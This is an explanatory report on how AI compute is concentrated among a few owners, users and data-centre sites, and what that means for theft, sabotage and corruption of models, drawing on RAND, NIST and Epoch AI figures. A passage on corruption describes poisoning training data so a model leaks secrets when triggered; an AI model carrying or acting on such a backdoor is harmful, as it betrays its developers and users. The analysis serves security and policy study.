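# Concentration of AI Compute in a Few Sites and Firms, and What It Means for Security

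## What a training site holds and who might attack it

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, and also the computing work those chips do. A handful of companies own most of the chips, and a growing share of them are in a few very large data-centre campuses.

A few sites are easier to count, inspect and guard than many, but each one is worth more to an attacker. Inspectors and attackers can also use the same public information to identify them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database of large AI data centres that draws on satellite images and public permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that cooling units and backup generators outside the buildings help to tell such a data centre from a warehouse.

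### Inside one large site

A site is one data-centre campus, meaning buildings in one place that share power and fast internal links. Microsoft announced one such site, Fairwater, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in September 2025. It is fairly well documented, though mostly by Microsoft itself. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, it covers 315 acres and has three large buildings. The chips sit in racks of 72, with links so fast that each rack behaves like a single processor. The network between racks carries 800 gigabits per second. An ordinary cloud data centre runs many small unrelated jobs, such as websites and e-mail, but Microsoft designed Fairwater so that hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips can work on a single model. It put the racks on two floors to shorten the cables between them, because longer cables would slow the chips down.

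Separate storage systems, five football fields long, hold the data that the chips use and produce. Air can't cool hardware this dense, so cold liquid circulates through the servers in a closed loop, and 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool the liquid. The chips have to shut down if the cooling stops.

The relevant measure of a site's power for computing is IT power, the electric power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI puts the total for a whole facility 20 to 50 per cent higher because of cooling, lighting and losses. Data centres usually keep generators and batteries in case the grid fails. Microsoft left these out for the AI chips at its second Fairwater site, near Atlanta, which saved money and building time, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). The company relies on a grid supply that it rates at 99.99 per cent availability, or about 53 minutes of outage a year. A longer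 grid failure would probably idle the chips, whether a storm or a saboteur caused it.

Attackers can also get in through the computing systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides these systems into four zones. The computing zone holds the chips, and the storage zone holds the files. The access zone handles traffic with the outside, from users' requests to incoming training data. Administrators configure and monitor the machines from the management zone, and they do much of this remotely. Each server has a small extra processor that works independently of the operating system and can restart the machine or replace its firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. An attacker who takes control of that processor can bypass many of the usual defences.

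Employees, contractors and administrators are also a security risk because they have legitimate access. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as insiders too. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment in the supply chain, before it is installed.

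Finally, sites connect to each other. Microsoft links its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites through a dedicated optical network and markets them as one "superfactory". They are still two sites, with separate buildings and power, even when one training job runs across both. The link adds to the attack surface (the points where an attacker could get into a system) because someone may intercept or alter traffic between the sites.

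### What the chips produce

To train a model, the chips take in text, images or video as tokens, which are small units of data. They predict the next token, compare the prediction with the right answer, and slightly adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They repeat this trillions of times.

The chips have to exchange their corrections constantly, so the network must be very fast and the process is fragile. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at such sites fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model part-way through training, and return to the latest one after a fault. If they save every four hours, a fault at a random moment wipes out two hours of work on average. But each checkpoint is another set of weights that a thief could steal, and one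 from late in the run is nearly the finished model.

Inference is running the finished model for users. It requires the weights to be in the chips' memory, on machines that answer requests from the internet at all hours, so a developer can't just store them offline once training ends. Some copies also leave the data centre. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker mentions weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice the speaker expects to fade.

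A model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, are worth stealing because they save the thief the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, roughly 750 words. Both models are old now, but they illustrate how much less it costs to use a stolen model than to make one. The thief can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

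The size of model weights helps the defender. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and monitoring systems can look for a transfer that large.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models with the same compute, are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, calls them "algorithmic insights" and includes know-how for every stage, from designing a model to running it cheaply. Such methods are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain per year (2 to the power 12/8, or 2.8). But the methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short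 conversation, so a fence around the data centre does little to protect them.

Anyone with enough chips can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen training method requires compute, data and skilled engineers before it yields anything. Once a thief has these, however, the method can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would not have had a model to run, but would have had an advantage in every model they went on to train.

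### What an attacker may want

An attacker may be after a copy of the weights, the algorithmic secrets, a corrupted model or a stopped site.

Theft of weights or secrets is a loss of information. A thief needs only one copy, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft and cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

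A stopped site is a loss of capacity. The attacker might cut the power, wreck the cooling, flood the machines with costly requests or bomb the building, and the damage depends on how much computing stops and for how long. Suppose a company has ten equal sites and keeps its weights at all of them. A thief has to succeed at only one site to get everything. A saboteur who stops one site takes away a tenth of the capacity, at least if the work can carry on elsewhere. (A single training run that spans all ten may halt until engineers restart it without the missing part.)

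An attacker can also corrupt a model, either by poisoning the training data so that the model learns something false or hidden, or by altering the weights directly. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed the memory of graphics chips and badly reduced a model's accuracy. Such attacks are hard to recognize because faulty chips sometimes give wrong results without warning too. Undetected corruption spreads to every copy of the model, but an owner who finds it may be able to restart from a clean checkpoint saved before the attack. Corruption can also be a means of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoned training data that causes a model to leak secrets when someone triggers it.

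Whether an attacker prefers theft or sabotage depends on who the attacker is. A rival developer that wants to catch up gains from theft but gains little from a blackout at a competitor's site. A government that wants to slow an adversary could gain from either. IAPS names China and Russia as states that may try to steal intellectual property or sabotage AI systems that armies, industry or critical infrastructure depend on.

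### RAND's five Security Levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker, so RAND ranked protection for model weights in five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system could plausibly stop. Each level has a matching class of attacker with a rough number of people, length of time and budget for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
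|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has fewer resources but better access) | $1 million |
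| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is larger than the budgets suggest, because a state also has legal cover, access to communications networks, and tools it has already paid for. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones.

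RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, so some may still succeed. If a system stops nine attempts in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND's definition of SL5 is more tentative. It describes a system for which one "could plausibly" claim such protection, and RAND added that nobody could achieve that level at the time. IAPS judged that the data centres now being built were not on track to resist advanced state attackers.

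The upper levels are based on expert judgement, and the 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about them. Some held that the measures RAND proposed for SL3 would already keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed far less about SL1 and SL2.

The scale is also limited to theft of weights, so no single level describes how secure a site is. RAND deliberately left out corruption and interruption, which means a site could earn a high level and still be easy to black out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to secrets, using the same five classes of attacker. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets only at level 2.

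### Sites, owners and users

Microsoft owns Fairwater, but it isn't the only company whose work runs there. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, among the users of the linked sites, along with Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team and Copilot products. A user here is the organisation that runs work on the chips, not the person typing a question. OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models whether or not it owns the chips. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, one of the largest owners of data centres, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle.

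Compute can be concentrated in sites, owners or users, and each kind of concentration creates different risks. Because sites are shared, a fire at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would disrupt both OpenAI and Copilot, but it would leave Microsoft's other campuses undamaged. Concentration in owners means that if Microsoft used the same management software on all its campuses, a flaw in it would expose them all, even if the same chips were spread over twenty more sites. Concentration in users creates risks that depend little on where the chips are or who owns them, such as an OpenAI engineer with access to the weights taking a bribe.

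Renting also divides the work of defence. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers want their data to stay private, the owner of a model wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to protect the building's machines from hostile code that a tenant may bring in. The safety of OpenAI's weights at a Microsoft site depends on Microsoft's guards and administrators, and OpenAI can't inspect everything they do. OpenAI also doesn't depend on a single site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes another one it uses, Stargate Abilene in Texas, which will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Each added site spreads OpenAI's compute over more places, but the same firm still uses all of it.

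## How concentrated AI compute is, and how that is measured

At the end of 2025, five companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. The five developers that used the most accounted for a little over a third of it, and the five largest known sites held about a tenth. These shares differ so much because one company can own many sites and rent them out to many users.

These figures are concentration ratios. A CR5 is the combined share of the five largest holders, and it means little unless the reader knows what the total includes.

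Nearly all the public estimates come from one research organisation, Epoch AI, and they depend on each other. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner has bought. An error in the estimates for owners can therefore carry over into the estimates for sites.

### Counting the world's chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

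Peak speed is a rougher guide to inference, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* accounts for both and reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

The world total is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but some of those chips weren't running yet. Vendors may record a sale when they deliver chips to a company that assembles servers, and the cloud company must then install the machines. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, took about three months to do this in the spring of 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go into operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

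The choice of total changes every share. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e was about 9 per cent of the chips sold, 11 per cent of a total of 16 million, and 14 per cent of a total of 12 million. The date matters even more, because the world's stock roughly tripled during 2025.

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. The total is the stock of chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and the data omit some owners. Epoch AI gives no error range for the 71 per cent. In an earlier edition, the share was about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 per cent at the start of 2024, so revisions of a few points seem normal.

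Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own. Epoch AI uses vendors' revenue to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. For Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI compute, it bases the split on Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, financial analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. On these estimates, Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google for around 9 per cent each. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to assign, because Epoch AI credits all of them to the designer.

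These in-house chips explain much of the concentration. The five hyperscalers account for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, well short of 71 per cent. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and that almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google's TPUs alone therefore provide about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

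The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to buy a large number of TPUs that year, so some TPUs would belong to a company other than Google.

Ownership can also be hard to determine. When outside investors own part of a site through a joint venture, Epoch AI informally assigns the chips to the technology company. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, so it controls more compute than it owns.

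### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. A lease can also change who uses a site without changing the ownership figures. In 2026, for example, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 site in Memphis (about 300,000 H100e) to its competitor Anthropic.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 20 to 30 per cent of the chips then running, depending on how long installation takes. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15 per cent. In September Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed with separate estimates for December 2025:

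| Developer | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of 16 million. If only 12 million were running, the share would be 51 per cent. Epoch AI's view in May that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute therefore depends on chips going into operation fairly quickly. The rest of the compute probably goes to smaller developers, openly published models, and other kinds of AI such as social media recommendation systems.

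The width of the intervals depends on what each company discloses. OpenAI has published its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI converts this into H100e using the specifications of the likely chips. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips among AI labs, advertising systems and (in Google's case) cloud customers. The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only US developers, so the leading Chinese ones are missing.

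The compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic probably also leave out the chips that hyperscalers use to run the two developers' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including these chips would add roughly a quarter to each developer's total. The omission matters for theft because these machines also hold copies of the weights that a thief could take.

AI compute is probably becoming more concentrated among its users. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the developers' growth to slow once they use most of the available chips, unless chip production speeds up.

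### Sites

The data on sites are less complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 6 November the estimate was 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of these sites are in the United States. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Sites under 100 megawatts are hard to find, but together they could hold a lot of compute.

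By the end of November Epoch AI covered 99 sites. The five largest are below, with the users that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026. (Cursor makes software for programmers.)

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
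| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Google owns more AI compute than anyone else but none of the five largest sites. It spreads its chips over many campuses, and the mid-2026 data list 16 under its name, some still under construction. A firm can therefore own a large share of all AI compute while each of its sites holds only a small share.

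The definition of a site also affects the ranking. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Such a site can be more spread out than a single campus, and a fire or a bomb would be unlikely to reach every building.

#### Megawatts and H100e

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute. It uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and has about 790 H100e per megawatt, against nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. The gap is wider for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or fewer than 480 per megawatt. Horinger has about 14 per cent of Colossus 2's power and between 5 and 6 per cent of its compute. Estimating how much computing an attack would stop requires the H100e figure, while megawatts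 are more useful for judging the electricity and cooling a site depends on.

Companies and researchers also include different equipment when they report a cluster's power in megawatts. A stock-market filing by SpaceX lists the first cluster at Colossus 2 at about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone, and counts the same cluster as 239 megawatts of IT power, which includes other computing equipment.

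#### How reliable the site estimates are

Epoch AI often has to infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the site could be larger than Colossus 2. Some errors are larger. Epoch AI at first mistook the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for a different type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

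Epoch AI's pages also give different figures for Colossus 2. The page for the site, updated in August 2026, lists 946 megawatts, reached in June, and projects 1,531 megawatts for early 2027, when a third building should be complete. The early November ranking still lists 946 megawatts and puts New Carlisle first. The late November edition raises the figure to 1,246 megawatts. The extra 300 megawatts is about half of the planned expansion, so part of the third building probably began operating early, though Epoch AI may instead have revised its estimate.

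Prometheus, fourth in the table, is another example. Epoch AI did not rank it among the top five days earlier, even though the mid-2026 data already listed it at about 760,000 H100e. The order of individual sites is much less certain than the fact that a few have around a million H100e each.

#### The largest sites' share of the world

Comparing sites with owners and users requires figures for the same date. At the end of 2025, the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data were New Carlisle (470,000 H100 equivalents, or H100e), Fairwater Atlanta (370,000), Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 (280,000 each) and Abilene (250,000). Together they had 1.65 million H100e, or 10 per cent of the 16 million running, and New Carlisle alone had 3 per cent.

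Only a rougher calculation is possible for November 2026. The five sites in the table have 28 per cent of the IT power of all 99 sites, and the database covers about 45 per cent of the world's compute. The five therefore have about 13 per cent of the world total, assuming that a megawatt supports about as much compute at these sites as at the others. Given the uncertainty about coverage alone, the share could be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. By the same method, Colossus 2 has about 4 per cent. Dividing its November capacity by the 16 million H100e of December 2025 would give 9 per cent.

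The largest AI sites are growing quickly, but so is the total amount of AI compute. The record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or slightly more than tripled each year. At the end of 2024 the largest site, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100e, about 1.5 per cent of all the AI compute sold by then. A year later New Carlisle had 2.4 per cent. The largest site's share may now fall for a while, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Some very large projects are due after that, including an expansion of Fairwater in Wisconsin to about 2,260 megawatts by 2028.

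### Countries

A site's location determines which government has direct authority over it. University of Oxford researchers counted where customers can rent AI chips from nine large cloud providers in the United States, China and Europe. According to an undated ITPro article, *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions across 33 countries had AI chips, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. In nine of the countries, the chips were suitable only for inference.

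By this count, China has 17 per cent of the AI cloud regions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the five US hyperscalers. The two results are compatible because the Oxford count gives every region the same weight, however many chips it has, and covers only public clouds. It leaves out Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus, whose owners aren't among the nine providers. The count shows where AI chips are available to rent, but it is a poor measure of how much computing each country has.

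An older study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), measured computing power using data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in that data set. The share owned by companies rose from about 40 to 80 per cent over the period, so their present dominance is fairly recent. Both figures cover only the systems in the data set, and worldwide shares could differ.

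Estimates for China are the least reliable. The mid-2026 site data included only one Chinese site, Alibaba's Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100e. Epoch AI had added Horinger by November. The 5 per cent figure for China also excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling probably doesn't change estimates of concentration much. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite US export controls. Even if all of them were H100s, 100,000 would be only 0.5% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* adds that trade records for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips passing through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

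### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

CR5, the combined share of the five largest holders, is the same whether those five are equal or one of them has nearly all of that share. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) instead. It is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares, which gives large holders more weight. The HHI is 10,000 (100²) if one holder has everything and 100 if a hundred holders have equal shares.

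Among owners of AI compute, Google's 25 per cent share contributes 25², or 625. If the other four hyperscalers split their 46 per cent equally, each has 11.5 per cent, and together they contribute 4 × 11.5², or 529. This brings the total for the five to about 1,150. An unequal split among the four would raise it somewhat. The remaining 29 per cent of compute adds at most about 140 if no other owner has more than 5 per cent.

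US competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine more closely. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. AI compute would be well below that threshold, even though five companies own 71 per cent of it. The index is lower still for users and sites. With 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, the five largest users contribute about 325 points and the five largest sites about 23.

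Authorities use the guidelines to judge whether sellers could raise prices or stop competing, so these scores are no reassurance about security. Meta doesn't sell cloud computing, so its chips wouldn't be counted in that market.

Risk can also rise as the score falls. Suppose one company runs a model alone, then shares the weights with nine others, and the ten split the work equally. The HHI for that model falls from 10,000 to 1,000, but a thief can now try to steal the weights from ten companies instead of one. The index also does not reflect weaknesses that several owners share, such as a flaw in Nvidia firmware they all use.

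### Which figure to use for which risk

The risk of physical loss is best judged from figures for individual sites, comparing each site with its user's total compute as well as the world's. New Carlisle had 3 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If Anthropic used all of it, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the site also had about 39 per cent of Anthropic's compute. SpaceXAI was even more exposed, with about 550,000 of its 615,000 H100e, or roughly nine-tenths, at its two Colossus sites in Memphis. A disaster there would hardly have affected the world total but would have stopped most of the company's work.

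Assessing the risk of theft starts with compute users, because they hold the weights and the algorithmic secrets. Their share of compute is a poor guide to this risk, because a thief needs only one copy of a model, whatever the size of its developer. The risk depends more on how many organisations hold a given model's weights, including the cloud companies that run it for their own customers, and on how well the weakest of them protects its copy.

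Owners matter most for control of access because they decide who may rent their chips. But the 71 per cent figure overstates how much compute they could withhold from others, because they use a lot of that compute themselves. Meta has about 10 per cent of the world's compute and rents out none. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Subtracting Meta's share and half of Google's leaves about 48 per cent, and Microsoft and Amazon use part of that for their own products.

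## Why large training runs gather in a few sites

For training, a company with a million chips prefers to put them on one campus or a few, mainly because the chips have to exchange data constantly while they work. It could in principle spread them over a hundred towns and use a little land and power in each. The concentration of chips among a few owners has more to do with money and credit.

### How chips merge their updates

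In a method called data parallelism, several groups of chips train a model together in steps. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the same batch of data. It then computes an update, a small correction to every weight. The groups average their updates and apply the result to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. The next step cannot start until they finish, so one slow group or link delays all the others.

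For a model with one trillion parameters (also called weights) at two bytes each, an update is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 1.6 terabits per second to keep up. If the sites merge their updates only every 100 steps, they have 1,000 seconds to send the same amount, and 16 gigabits per second is enough.

The calculation makes several simplifications. It assumes that data can flow during the whole step, although much of an update is ready only near the end. It counts one transfer per site, but a common merging method sends about twice that volume over each link. It also ignores delays, lost data and compression, and assumes that merging a hundred times less often does not harm the model.

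A company with its own fibre can handle even the higher figure of 1.6 terabits per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a feasibility study from October 2025, assumes that one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so two channels would be enough.

The exchanges inside each copy of the model are much harder to run over long distances. A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide every copy among many chips. Some chips share the arithmetic within a single layer, and others pass results from one layer to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, servers exchange tens, and ordinary training methods rely on delays of less than ten microseconds. A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so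 100 kilometres of cable adds about 500 microseconds each way. Engineers therefore usually keep each copy on one campus and send only the merged updates further.

Breakdowns are another reason to keep a training run on one site. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. On a single campus, the operator can replace a failed machine with a spare. Long-distance links add points of failure and complicate checkpointing and scheduling.

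### Permits, staff and power contracts

Epoch AI's study lists several practical advantages of a single campus. A company that builds in ten places needs ten sets of permits and has to find skilled workers and materials in each place. Buildings on one campus can also share a substation, cooling equipment, storage and repair crews. The builders can repeat one design and switch on each building when it is ready.

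Speed matters because idle chips are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the server racks for a 10-gigawatt cluster cost about $150 billion, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings. If the racks stay useful for five years, each month they sit unused for lack of power or a finished building wastes about $2.5 billion.

A single campus is also the safer choice when future training methods are uncertain. It can run any method that works across scattered sites, and some methods may need more communication than scattered sites can support.

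Power contracts favour a few large owners. A utility that builds transmission lines for a data centre loses money if the customer goes bankrupt or demand for AI falls. Epoch AI thinks this risk is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build data centres for them.

### What pushes compute outward

The same contracts work against very large sites. Utilities often prefer several smaller loads in different regions because they can find new customers for those more easily. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take more than 55 months. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power, but in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid supply. Even the highest-capacity US transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. *ScaleAcross*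 (2026) identifies heat and the density of the computing equipment as further limits on a single data centre.

Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for example, has about 800 megawatts to spare because it runs only when local demand peaks. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year.

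These limits depend partly on who wants the power. In an analysis of a hypothetical national AI project, Epoch AI calculated that expanding the planned sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts each would take only about 2 per cent of generating capacity in Texas and 6 per cent in Pennsylvania. A government could requisition that power from nearby plants, but a company has to negotiate for it.

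Inference is much easier to spread across sites than training, because each copy of a finished model answers its own users and has nothing to merge with the others. Being near those users saves little time, however. Epoch AI estimates that spreading sites across a region the size of the eastern United States would save at most 25 milliseconds, while many models take seconds to begin an answer. Laws that require data to stay within a country are probably a stronger reason to spread inference, and *ScaleAcross* also lists them among the motives for spreading training.

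### One owner with several campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training that one party coordinates across many sites from training to which many parties contribute chips. Both avoid using a single giant campus. In the first, one company chooses the locations, connects them with dedicated fibre and decides who may enter, while in the second, strangers may join over the internet and leave without warning.

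Large companies already train across several sites. According to the same paper, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, while xAI trained Grok 3 at a single site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model, though how many and how far apart isn't clear. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites are another example. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Transformer that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

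#### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's feasibility study modelled a hypothetical training run spread across data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites. Together they would train a 72-trillion-parameter model in 100 days, using about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time.

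The study assumes that each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, to merge updates quickly enough. Signals would take 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, and transmitting the data would take about another 190 milliseconds. Merging would therefore add less than 5 per cent to the length of each step, even if computing paused during the merge. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

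The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller runs. The largest batch used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was only 63 million tokens. With batches that small, a step would last about 0.27 seconds, and merging would make the run about 80 per cent longer unless the sites had faster links or computed while they sent data. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), which simulates training across two data centres, also warns that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips idle for a significant part of the time.

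Epoch AI doubts that the 23 plants could supply that much power, and it doesn't expect companies to choose such a network while they can still enlarge single campuses. It expects them to split clusters above 10 gigawatts across sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Each site would still be among the largest data centres in the world or close to it.

### Merging less often

The 6-petabit links are necessary because the sites merge after every step. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method from Google DeepMind that merges much less often. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, often 100 or more. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. If M sites take part, the method averages these differences:

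Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_site)

An optimiser, the rule that turns a correction into new weights, then uses Δ to adjust the shared model, and every site continues training from there. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but the peak doesn't fall if all the sites send everything at once. A later version of the method sends the weights in fragments at different times, which is how the link in the trillion-parameter example could run at a steady 16 gigabits per second.

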